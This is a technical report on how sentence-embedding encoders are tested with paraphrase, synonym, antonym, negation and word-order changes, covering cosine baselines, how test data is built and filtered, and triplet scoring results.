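# Testing Sentence Embeddings with Paraphrase, Synonym, Antonym and Word-Order Changes

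## What sentence embeddings are and what these tests ask of them

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a language model produces for a sentence. This report calls any model that produces sentence embeddings an encoder, whatever its design. Sentences with similar meanings should have vectors that are close together, and unrelated sentences should have vectors that are far apart, so that a computer can compare meanings by comparing numbers. Search engines, clustering tools, and chatbots that fetch relevant passages before answering all rely on embeddings. Much of their appeal is speed. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours if BERT, a language model from 2018, processes every pair jointly, but about five seconds with one vector per sentence.

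A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence as one vector, so a program that relies on the embedding can use only the information that vector preserves. A search engine's overall success is a poor guide to what is preserved, so researchers also test embeddings directly. They change a sentence in a controlled way (paraphrase it, swap one word for a synonym or an antonym, add a "not", or reorder the words) and measure how far the embedding moves. It should move very little for a synonym and noticeably more for an antonym.

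### From words to one vector

An encoder first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In older systems, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. In a transformer, the network design behind BERT and most language models since, a token's vector also depends on its position and the tokens around it. Pooling then combines the token vectors into one. Mean pooling averages them coordinate by coordinate, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate. Some encoders instead use the vector of a single token, either the special marker at the start of BERT's input or the last token in a text-generating model, where only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text.

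To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, nearly everyone uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Take *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3). The coordinate products sum to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine of *u* and (6, 8) is 1 because they point the same way, even though (6, 8) is twice as long. The cosine of *u* and (−4, 3) is 0 because they are at a right angle.

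Pooling alone does not make these cosines meaningful. Reimers and Gurevych checked how well cosines from unmodified BERT followed human similarity ratings, on a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation. Averaged token vectors reached 54.81 and the start marker 29.19. What improved matters was further training on pairs of sentences, and the usual form of it today is contrastive training. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give the standard loss for a sentence with embedding *h* and a partner of similar meaning with embedding *h*⁺:

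$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(h,\,h_{j}^{+})/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over the partners of all sentences in the same training batch. The loss is small when the sentence is much closer to its own partner than to the other partners, so training pulls partners together and pushes the rest apart. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in cosine. Many training methods add hard negatives, which are sentences that resemble the original but differ in meaning. Gao and colleagues used contradictions as hard negatives. For each original sentence, annotators had written one sentence that must be true given the original and one that must be false, and the false one served as the hard negative.

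### The encoders that recur

Most of the studies in this field compare encoders from a fairly short list.

- Averaged GloVe vectors. GloVe (2014) gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. The sentence embedding is the plain average.
- InferSent, from Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, runs a recurrent network over GloVe vectors in both directions and max-pools the output. Its training task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.
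- The Universal Sentence Encoder comes in two versions, which Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, describe: a transformer that sums its token vectors, and a cheaper network that starts from the average of the vectors for single words and adjacent word pairs.
- LASER, by Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, is one recurrent encoder for 93 languages. It learned by translation, with a second network producing the translated sentence from the embedding alone.
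- Sentence-BERT (2019) is BERT with mean pooling and further training on entailment data.
- SimCSE (2021) applies the contrastive loss above to BERT or its successor RoBERTa. The unsupervised version passes the same sentence through the network twice, with different random parts of the network switched off (a technique called dropout), and treats the two results as partners.
- Hidden states of text-generating models, the internal vectors of a model like LLaMA, can serve as embeddings with no further training at all.
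- Current embedding models such as Qwen3 Embedding, Gemini Embedding and KaLM-Embedding adapt large language models with huge curated and synthetic training sets.

How well a language model's hidden states work as sentence embeddings depends on how they are extracted. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseEOL*, tested LLaMA-2-7B on seven sets of human similarity ratings. The last token's vector gave an average correlation of 31.88, and the mean of all tokens gave 47.06. Prompting the model to put the sentence's meaning "in one word" raised the last token's score to 74.88, about level with Sentence-BERT, without changing the model's weights.

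The strength of current sentence embedding models seems to come mostly from the underlying model's pre-training. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) trained BERT-style and text-generating models from scratch under matched conditions, and the BERT-style models produced better embeddings on average. Text-generating models did better only when they had already been pre-trained on about ten trillion tokens. The rest of the method would have been familiar in 2021. It uses two stages of contrastive training, first on loosely matched pairs and then on supervised pairs and triplets with hard negatives, with mean pooling and cosine similarity.

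### Invariance and sensitivity

Separate tests check an embedding for two possible failures, a lack of invariance and a lack of sensitivity. Invariance means that the embedding changes very little when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Sensitivity means that a change in meaning changes the embedding, even if the wording is almost the same.

A sentence encoder should place sentences with the same meaning close together and sentences with different meanings further apart. A test of only one of these properties can be passed by a useless encoder. An encoder that maps every sentence to the same point gives every pair a cosine of 1, so it passes any synonym or paraphrase test. An encoder that gives each distinct sentence its own random vector gives every pair of different sentences a cosine of about 0, so it detects every antonym and negation but also separates sentences that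 differ only by a harmless synonym. A common design therefore tests both properties with a triplet: an original sentence, a version with the same meaning, and a foil that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. The encoder passes if it scores the same-meaning version closer to the original than the foil. The first useless encoder ties on every triplet, and the second is right half the time by chance.

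Something like the second failure can happen in real training. Gao and colleagues measure alignment (how close sentences of similar meaning lie) and uniformity (how evenly embeddings spread out). When they turned off dropout in unsupervised SimCSE, the two embeddings of each sentence became identical, so the loss could only push different sentences apart. Uniformity improved greatly, but alignment got much worse, and the correlation with human ratings on one benchmark fell from 82.5 to 71.1. Uniformity is a weaker requirement than sensitivity, though, because it concerns sentences in general, most of which have little to do with each other. An encoder can spread those out well and still put a sentence right next to its negation.

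Averaging word vectors discards word order. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "the" has the vector (0, 1), "dog" (4, 1), "bit" (1, 5) and "man" (3, 2). The five vectors in "the dog bit the man" sum to (8, 10), and their average is (1.6, 2). "The man bit the dog" contains the same five vectors, so its embedding is identical and the cosine between the two is 1. This would be true with any numbers, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Adding vectors for adjacent word pairs, as the version of the Universal Sentence Encoder that needs less compute does, helps only a little here, because the two sentences share "the dog", "bit the" and "the man" and differ only in "dog bit" and "man bit".

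Transformers can give different embeddings to sentences that contain the same words in a different order, because their token vectors depend on position and context. In practice, the difference may be small. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) generated 672 sentences on the pattern "The cat quickly chases the robot" and estimated how much each shared element adds to the cosine of a pair. For MPNet, an encoder trained on more than a billion sentence pairs, sharing both subject and object raised the cosine by 2.98 standard deviations over sharing neither. Sharing the two nouns in swapped roles raised it by 2.85. Keeping the nouns in the same roles therefore added 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for sharing the verb.

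Ordinary similarity ratings do little to show whether an embedding captures word order. Averaged GloVe vectors cannot represent word order, yet they scored 61.32 in Reimers and Gurevych's comparison, higher than averaged BERT vectors. This suggests that few of the rated sentence pairs depended on who did what to whom.

### Why 0.8 is not always 0.8

Cosine runs from −1 to 1, but 0.8 does not mean "very similar" for every encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would score close to 0, with deviations of about one over the square root of the number of coordinates, or roughly 0.03 for LASER's 1,024 coordinates. Real encoders tend to crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy, which gives even unrelated sentences high cosines.

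An encoder's random-pair baseline is the average cosine it gives to unrelated sentences, and it varies widely between encoders. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2023) measured this baseline on questions from Quora, alongside pairs that human annotators had marked as duplicates or as related but different.

| Encoder | Unrelated questions | Related but different | Duplicates |
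|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| LASER | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| InferSent | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is well above Sentence-BERT's average for questions that only share a topic, but barely above InferSent's. InferSent gives two unrelated questions a score of 0.58, which would be respectable from other models.

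Newer encoders can also give unrelated texts high cosines. E5 is a widely used family of contrastively trained models, and the cosines of one of them fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, according to its documentation, Hugging Face's *e5 small v2*. In a user thread, Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, "armadillo" and "read" score 0.79. The developers attribute the high cosines to the training temperature of 0.01. The default in a popular training library is 0.05, according to Hugging Face's *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*. The loss formula makes this explanation plausible. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies a partner's weight by *e*⁵, or about 148, compared with 2.7 at a temperature of 0.05. Small gaps in cosine are therefore enough to make the loss low at the lower temperature, so training doesn't force the embeddings further apart.

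The simplest correction is to subtract the baseline, as Ethayarajh did for individual word vectors in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). In the paper's example, a word's vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. Those vectors are nearly the same if random words average 0, but they differ more than random words do if random words average 0.99. Subtraction corrects for the baseline but not for differences in scale between encoders, since 0.05 is a sizeable difference for E5 and a small one for Sentence-BERT. Nikolaev and Padó instead expressed each cosine in standard deviations from the encoder's mean. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check on an encoder's geometry for determining when cosine is reliable.

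Triplets are less affected by differences in encoders' cosine ranges, because they depend only on which of two cosines from the same encoder is larger. The differences matter again if a tester requires the same-meaning version to score higher by a fixed margin, since a margin of 0.1 is a third of E5's working range and about a tenth of Sentence-BERT's.

### Nothing to train

Two older ways of examining embeddings involve fitting a classifier. A trained probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the embedding; if it succeeds, the embedding must contain that information. Downstream benchmarks like SentEval do much the same with practical tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The tests described here measure the cosine similarity between embeddings directly, without fitting anything.

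Probes and cosine tests can give different results for the same embeddings, because a probe can detect information that barely affects the cosine, which is the comparison people actually use. For example, if embeddings had 1,000 coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and negating a sentence flipped only one of them, a probe could learn to read that coordinate and detect negation perfectly. But the cosine between a sentence and its negation would be 998/1,000, so a search engine that ranks by cosine would treat the two as near duplicates.

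Mahajan and colleagues call their tests unsupervised for this reason, meaning that the tests fit no classifier and require no downstream task. People still help prepare the data. The paraphrases in that study come from three collections with human labels, and a tester may well want someone to check that a supposed synonym preserves the meaning.

Much of the general vocabulary for such tests comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models by their inputs and outputs alone. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter and expects the same prediction. For example, switching the city in a complaint about an airline should not change the detected sentiment. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to the end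 of the complaint, for instance, should not make the sentiment more positive. Neither test requires a correct answer for the original sentence, only an expected relation between the outputs before and after the change. Paraphrase and synonym tests of embeddings are invariance tests, while antonym, negation and word-order tests are directional. CheckList mostly examines labels, which either change or stay the same, but an embedding nearly always changes a little, so the tester has to decide how much change is too much.

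CheckList's results are a good reason to run both kinds of test. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model that detects duplicate questions. It made no errors on pairs where "not" changed the meaning, such as becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased". But it failed on 88.6% of pairs where "not" came with an antonym and the meaning stayed the same, such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A test set with only the first kind of pair would have given the model a perfect score for negation.

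## How test sentences are built and what each change should do

Testing invariance or sensitivity requires sentence pairs with a known relation in meaning. The usual way to get them is to change one sentence in several ways. Here are eight variants of "The jury considered the driver guilty."

| Change | Result | Expected similarity to the original | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | In the jurors' opinion, the driver had committed the crime. | High | The wording and structure are new, but the claim is the same |
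| Synonym replacement | The jury deemed the driver guilty. | High | "Deemed" means the same as "considered" here |
| Active to passive | The driver was considered guilty by the jury. | High | Everyone keeps the same role |
| Negated antonym | The jury considered the driver not innocent. | High | "Not" and "innocent" cancel out |
| Antonym replacement | The jury considered the driver innocent. | Lower | The verdict is the opposite |
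| Negation | The jury did not consider the driver guilty. | Lower | The new sentence denies the original |
| Subject-object swap | The driver considered the jury guilty. | Lower | The words are the same, but the accuser and the accused have changed places |
| Random word swap | The jury driver the considered guilty. | Usually lower | The words no longer form a sentence |

"Lower" means lower than for the first four variants. Researchers disagree about how much lower.

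The negated antonym is a useful check on the antonym and negation tests because it should keep the original meaning. An encoder that lowers the similarity whenever a "not" or an antonym appears will get it wrong. *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduced Helsinki-NLP's *SemAntoNeg*, a test set based on this idea. Each of its 3,152 items pairs an input sentence containing an adjective with three candidates: one with an antonym, one with a negation and one with both. Only the last should keep the meaning. This works best for pairs of adjectives with no middle ground. A defendant who is not innocent is guilty, but tea that is not cold may be lukewarm. Plain negation doesn't necessarily imply the opposite either, since a jury that did not consider the driver guilty may have been undecided.

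Published examples are often messier than those in the table. In their 2023 paper, Mahajan and colleagues start from "Levin's attorney, Bo Hitchcock, declined to comment last Friday." The synonym version replaces "declined" with "refused", which is a little blunter but fine. The antonym version uses "accepted to comment", which is not idiomatic English. "Accept" is the opposite of "decline" for an offer, but the opposite of declining to comment is agreeing to comment. The paraphrase is "Hitchcock has declined to comment on the case, as has Levin", which leaves out Friday and adds that Levin declined too.

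These flaws can make an encoder look worse or better than it is. A loose paraphrase should get a lower similarity than a true one, so it makes a good encoder look worse. An awkward antonym version may get a lower similarity because it is awkward, which makes a poor encoder look better.

### Where the variants come from

Paraphrases usually come from collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled as having the same meaning or not. The three collections that Mahajan and colleagues used contain questions from Quora, sentences from news articles, and Wikipedia sentences that share most of their words. *ALIGN-SIM*, a larger follow-up by Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024), reports that a small number of the pairs labelled "same meaning" were not true paraphrases. Many of the pairs labelled "different meaning" were partial paraphrases, so the researchers shuffled those sentences to get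 unrelated pairs.

"Same meaning" is a vague standard. Annotators in a 2019 study by Gold and colleagues had to judge whether two sentences had approximately the same meaning, and careful people can disagree about "approximately". The guidelines for that study appear in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022). Whether two sentences are paraphrases can also depend on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which are paraphrases unless the club is, say, a sports club.

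The standard source of synonyms and antonyms is WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Mahajan and colleagues replaced one, two or three randomly chosen verbs or adjectives with WordNet synonyms. For the antonym version, they replaced exactly one word. The main risk is that a program takes a synonym from the wrong set. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the film review "I highly recommend it" as an example. "Recommend" can mean "express a good opinion of", with the synonym "commend", or "push for", with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". WordNet lists all three words under "recommend", so a program could write "I highly urge it", which is not what the reviewer meant.

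Replacements taken from WordNet often match the wrong sense of the original word. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 such replacements in news texts and found that only 20.2% matched the sense used in the text, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. These figures don't carry over directly to tests of embeddings. The replacements came from an attack, a program that searches for word changes that make a classifier fail, and such a search may well favour bad synonyms. Chiang and Lee also used software to identify the sense of each original word, and that software makes mistakes. Still, a test with random replacements and no check on word sense is likely to contain many false synonyms.

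A synonym with the right sense can still change the strength of a claim. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language models, illustrates synonym replacement by turning "He loves NLP" into "He likes NLP".

Other automatic sources of synonyms are worse than WordNet. One method hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. Among BERT's top 30 predictions, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.08 synonyms with the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. This makes sense because BERT predicts words that fit the gap, and "hot" and "cold" fit most of the same gaps.

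Changes to grammar are easier to write as rules. Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018), in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, negated sentences by putting "not" before the first verb or "there is no" at the start. They swapped subject and object only in sentences where somebody does something to get somebody else to act, such as "Matilda encouraged Sophia to compete in a match." Both names refer to people, so the swapped sentence is as plausible as the original. Without such a restriction, a swap can produce an odd sentence. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, mention "the horse eats leaves", which would become "leaves eat the horse". They argue that an odd foil is still valid because it no longer means the same as the original. That is true, but an encoder could then pass by reacting to the oddity, without representing who did what. A swap can also leave the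 meaning unchanged, as when "Anna married Ben" becomes "Ben married Anna".

Even a simple rule like turning active into passive can lose information. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their rule with "Harley asked Abigail to bake some muffins", which becomes "Abigail is asked to bake some muffins." The new sentence omits Harley and changes the past tense to the present.

Random word swaps are the easiest change to make but give the least control over the result. "The jury considered the driver guilty" has six words, so there are 15 ways to swap two of them. Swapping the two occurrences of "the" changes nothing. Swapping "jury" and "driver" gives the subject-object swap from the table. Swapping "driver" and "guilty" gives "The jury considered the guilty driver", which is grammatical but treats the driver's guilt as a fact and leaves the verdict open. Most of the other swaps give nonsense. A test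 built from random swaps therefore mixes unchanged sentences, sentences with a new meaning and nonsense.

The last common method is to ask a language model for the variants. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,200 words and asked for sentences containing each word, along with variants that kept it. Their instructions included worked examples, some of which were faulty:

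- For synonyms, "Several of the questions" becomes "Numerous of the questions", which is ungrammatical.
- For negation, an artist whom fans adored for her "captivating" performances becomes one they did not adore because of her "underwhelming" ones. The instructions ask for a sentence that differs only in the negation, but this one also changes the reason.

A better model might not fix this, because it would follow the same examples. The rule that one word must stay in place also causes problems. In one generated pair, a sunset that people "deeply cherished and adored" becomes one they "deeply despised and adored". The model had to keep "adored", so it reversed only half of the phrase and produced a contradiction.

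A more elaborate method, which Li and colleagues use, edits a graph of the sentence's meaning and generates a new sentence from the result.

### Checking the sentences

The most direct check is to have people read the sentences. Zhu and colleagues had annotators check their automatic edits for grammar and meaning, which they considered particularly important for the synonyms. This is practical for a few hundred items per test, about as many as that study had. For larger sets, researchers usually check a sample.

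A human check of test sentences covers only what the annotators were asked. Li and colleagues had two annotators compare 200 of their foils with the original sentences, and in at least 98% of cases the annotators agreed that the meaning had changed. But they weren't asked how it had changed, so a foil that was supposed to swap two roles and instead lost half of the sentence would also have passed. The annotators also judged 34% to 45% of the foils less fluent than their originals, depending on the annotator and the source of the sentences, so an encoder might separate foils from paraphrases partly by fluency.

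Automatic filters take less effort, but several popular ones don't work well. One discards a new sentence if its embedding is too far from the original's. Chiang and Lee tried this with the Universal Sentence Encoder and found that sentences with antonyms scored about as high as sentences with synonyms, so no threshold could separate them. This filter would also make a test of encoders circular, because one encoder's errors would affect which sentences are used to test the others.

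A filter that compares individual words does better with antonyms, provided the word vectors were specially trained to keep antonyms apart, but it is poor at distinguishing synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong sense. Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors into each of 1,039 news texts, and a popular checker reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

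A better filter is an entailment model, which labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Researchers keep the contradictions as foils and the entailments as paraphrases. For paraphrases, the check should run in both directions, because "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick" but not the other way around.

Li and colleagues kept only foils that their entailment model labelled as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. This strict filter leaves few bad items, but it can bias the test by favouring some changes over others. For example, replacing "snake" with "animal" in "The snake bites the tiger" gives a sentence that follows from the original, so a filter for contradictions should remove it. Replacements of this kind made up only 5% to 8% of the final foils, while negations and antonyms together made up about two thirds. Some of this imbalance may predate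 the filtering.

Second, the filter keeps the cases that are clear-cut for an entailment model. InferSent and Sentence-BERT were also trained on entailment data, so the remaining foils may be easier for them than the discarded ones.

To test the filter's effect, Li and colleagues repeated their evaluation with foils to which the entailment model gave a 50% to 80% probability of being neither entailment nor contradiction. The encoders ranked nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91, which is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the strict filter. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves. The same entailment model also chose both sets of foils, so the comparison does not test how much the results depend on that model.

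### How far an antonym should move the embedding

Nobody disputes that a synonym should leave the embedding almost where it was. For antonyms and negation, there are two views.

Mahajan and colleagues list the antonym version as "diverse from original" in both their 2023 paper and *ALIGN-SIM*. They argue that an antonym usually changes a sentence's meaning significantly, so the changed sentence's embedding should differ somewhat from the original's.

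Zhu and colleagues compare "A rabbit is jumping over the fence" with "A rabbit is not jumping over the fence." The two sentences support very different conclusions, but the researchers expect a fairly high cosine because both are about rabbits, jumping and fences. A high cosine for this pair therefore isn't evidence of a fault. So they add "A rabbit is hopping over the fence" and require only that its cosine with the original be higher than the negated sentence's.

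The second view is the better default. An encoder has to place a sentence about rabbits relative to every other sentence, and nearly all of those are about something else. If the sentence's negation had to be as far away as a sentence about tax law, the embeddings would no longer reflect that the two rabbit sentences share a topic.

In practice, the two camps are closer than their wording suggests. The formal test that Mahajan and colleagues use for antonyms also compares two similarities. The paraphrase must score higher than the antonym version by a minimum margin, so the remaining disagreement is about how large that margin should be. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) sets a similar but looser standard, under which negated and antonym versions should score lower, on average, than pairs that experts had rated as highly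 similar. That comparison is less controlled than a triplet because the two averages come from different sentences.

Behind this disagreement is the question of what cosine similarity is supposed to measure. There are at least three candidates:

- **Relatedness** means having to do with the same things. "Guilty" and "innocent" are closely related, and so are "jury" and "verdict".
- **Similarity** means being alike in meaning. "Guilty" and "innocent" are alike in some ways, since both describe a person's legal position, and opposite in the way that matters most.
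- **Equivalence** means that each sentence entails the other. In its strict form, it is a yes-or-no matter.

These three do not lie on a single scale. Li and colleagues cite Budanitsky and Hirst, who argued in 2006 that similarity is not an adequate stand-in for relatedness, and add that it is still unclear which aspects of meaning annotators were rating in well-known collections of human ratings. Under the guidelines for Gold and colleagues, annotators judge paraphrase, entailment, contradiction, specificity (whether one text is more specific than the other) and similarity separately rather than on one scale. For entailment and specificity, they see each pair twice, once in each order.

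The order matters because those relations can hold in only one direction. Cosine can't represent that, since the cosine of *u* and *v* always equals the cosine of *v* and *u*. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" get the same score in either order.

An encoder that has learned relatedness is therefore working correctly when it gives "guilty" and "innocent" a high cosine. This is another reason to test the order of similarities. A good synonym scores higher than an antonym on similarity and equivalence, and it should score at least nearly as high on relatedness. The order is less certain when the same-meaning version is a loose paraphrase. A paraphrase that omits Friday and adds Levin may be less related to the original than the antonym version, which keeps all the same people and events.

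### Does a scrambled sentence mean anything?

Subject-object swaps and random swaps both keep the words and change their order, but they are different tests. Swapping the subject and object of "The jury considered the driver guilty" gives "The driver considered the jury guilty," which has a clear but different meaning. A random swap can produce "The jury driver the considered guilty," which has no meaning by the rules of English grammar, although a reader can guess what the writer probably meant.

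Mahajan and colleagues say that swapping words should completely destroy the meaning, so the scrambled sentence should end up far from the original. But most readers of their example, "Levin's attorney to Bo Hitchcock, declined, comment last Friday", would still gather that an attorney declined to comment. Zhu and colleagues cut a sentence at a chosen word and exchange the two parts, and they say only that the result probably no longer conveys the original meaning properly. They expect a paraphrase to score higher than the reordered sentence on average, not in every case.

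There is good reason to want a scrambled sentence to stay close to the original, because people type search queries as loose strings of keywords, and a search engine should handle "guilty driver jury" about as well as a full sentence. A high score for a scrambled sentence may therefore show a useful tolerance of bad grammar. A high score for a subject-object swap is harder to defend, because the swapped sentence is grammatical and makes a different claim. The subject-object swap is the better test of whether word order contributes to meaning.

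*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* shows how expectations for different changes can conflict. The researchers expect a statement and the corresponding question to have similar embeddings, because they regard the difference as one of tone, but they expect a scrambled sentence to have a different embedding. One of their scrambled sentences begins "was the famous actor adored by millions of fans", which is the question form of the original. An embedding close to the original's would therefore be correct for this string in the first test but wrong in the second.

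### Three ways to score a test

We write *s*(*a*, *b*) for the cosine similarity of the embeddings of sentences *a* and *b*. A test has *n* original sentences *x*ᵢ. Each has a same-meaning version *p*ᵢ, a foil *f*ᵢ, or both.

**Average similarity** is the mean cosine between the originals and one kind of variant *v*ᵢ, such as the synonym versions:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,v_i)$$

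The average cosine for synonym versions, *s̄*, is easy to compute but means little without the random-pair baseline *r*, the encoder's average for unrelated sentences. *ALIGN-SIM* corrects for the baseline by multiplying *s̄* by 1 − *r*, which penalizes encoders with a high baseline too heavily. Suppose encoder A averages 0.95 for synonym versions and 0.60 for unrelated sentences, while encoder B averages 0.85 and 0.05. The adjusted scores are 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for A and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 for B, but A could not have scored above 0.40 even if every synonym version had a cosine of 1. A fairer measure is how far the average has risen from the baseline towards 1, which is (*s̄* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). This gives 0.88 for A and 0.84 for B, reversing their order.

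**Triplet accuracy** is the share of triplets in which the same-meaning version scores higher than the foil:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i,p_i)>s(x_i,f_i)\big]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 if it is false. The baseline doesn't affect the result here, but a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3. The result also depends on how many words the paraphrase and the foil each share with the original.

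Triplet accuracy does not show whether one threshold would work for all sentences. Suppose one original scores 0.95 with its paraphrase and 0.90 with its foil, and another scores 0.80 and 0.70. Both triplets pass, so the accuracy is 100%. But the first foil scores higher than the second paraphrase, so no single threshold separates paraphrases from foils. AUROC, which Li and colleagues report alongside triplet accuracy, reflects this overlap because it compares every paraphrase pair with every foil pair. Here it is 0.75, since the paraphrase pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons.

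**Accuracy above a margin** requires the same-meaning version to win by more than a set amount ε:

$$\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i,p_i)-s(x_i,f_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

With ε = 0 this is the same as triplet accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues describe ε as the smallest difference a person would expect, but they did not ask people, and they don't settle on a value. In the 2023 paper they tried values from −0.3 to 0.3 and plotted how many sentences passed at each one. A plot like this is more informative than one arbitrary cut-off. However, negative values need care, because at ε = −0.1 an encoder can pass a triplet even though it puts the foil closer than the paraphrase.

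A researcher needs evidence from outside the test to justify a particular margin. One source is the noise in the encoder's scores. If five equally good synonyms give cosines that differ by 0.03, a lead of 0.01 over an antonym shows very little. Another source is human ratings of how much closer the paraphrase is than the foil. The researcher could work out what difference in cosine corresponds to those ratings for each encoder.

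The intended use is usually the best guide to what each change should do. Suppose a chatbot saves its answers and reuses one whenever a new question has a cosine above 0.9 with a saved question. If a paraphrase scores 0.99 and a negated question scores 0.92, the paraphrase scores 0.07 higher, but both pass the threshold and the chatbot gives the wrong answer to the negated question. The designer needs paraphrases to score above 0.9 and foils, such as the negated question, to score below it. The size of the gap matters less.

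How the embeddings will be used also determines which changes should lower the cosine. Someone searching for trials of a drug wants both those that found a benefit and those that didn't, so a high cosine between "The drug reduced pain" and "The drug did not reduce pain" is helpful. In a program that merges duplicate findings, the same high cosine is a serious fault because the program could merge opposite findings.

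## Triplet and minimal-pair tests of single contrasts

The most direct way to test an encoder is to pick one contrast, such as a synonym against a negation, and build several hundred examples of it. Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this with triplets, and Vahtola and colleagues (2022) with a choice among three candidate paraphrases. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) uses minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one word or one negation. Accuracy in the first two studies ranges from zero to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from how each encoder combines its word vectors and from its training data.

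### Five contrasts and five encoders

Zhu and colleagues changed sentences in seven ways: two kinds of negation, verb synonyms, passives, subject-object swaps, inversions around a pivot word, and extraction of embedded clauses ("Octel said the purchase was expected" becomes "The purchase was expected"). They combined these versions into five sets of triplets. For the pivot set, they took the same-meaning sentences from SICK, a collection of human-rated sentence pairs based on image and video captions.

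Two of the five encoders, averaged GloVe vectors and InferSent, appear in the list of recurring encoders. Concatenated p-means combines the plain average of the word vectors with other kinds of mean in one long vector. Sent2Vec averages vectors for words and short sequences of words. *Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) introduced SkipThought, a recurrent network trained on about 11,000 novels to predict the sentences before and after a given one.

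The table shows the percentage of triplets that each encoder passed.

| Should be closer, against should be further (items) | GloVe average | p-means | Sent2Vec | SkipThought | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb synonym, against "not" (674) | 13.06 | 6.82 | 41.99 | 78.19 | 91.10 |
| Two negated versions, against either one and the original (516) | 1.56 | 0.19 | 1.56 | 22.96 | 85.78 |
| Embedded clause, against "not" (567) | 4.58 | 2.46 | 32.92 | 19.51 | 18.45 |
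| Passive, against subject-object swap (445) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.71 | 2.24 |
| Paraphrase, against inversion around a pivot (623) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.84 | 72.92 |

Guessing would give 50% in every row except the second, where it would give about 33% because one of three pairs has to be the closest.

The 13% score of averaged GloVe vectors on negation is therefore much worse than chance. They usually placed the negated sentence closer to the original than the synonym version. The average cosine with the original was 0.974 for the synonym versions and 0.988 for the negated ones, so adding "not" lowered the cosine less than half as much as substituting a synonym. Adding "not" puts one more vector into the average, while replacing "talking" with "chatting" takes one vector out and puts a different one in. Either change could have the larger effect, depending on the vectors. But "not"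 occurs in so many contexts that its vector probably points in much the same direction as the average of any ordinary sentence, so adding it hardly changes the direction of the average.

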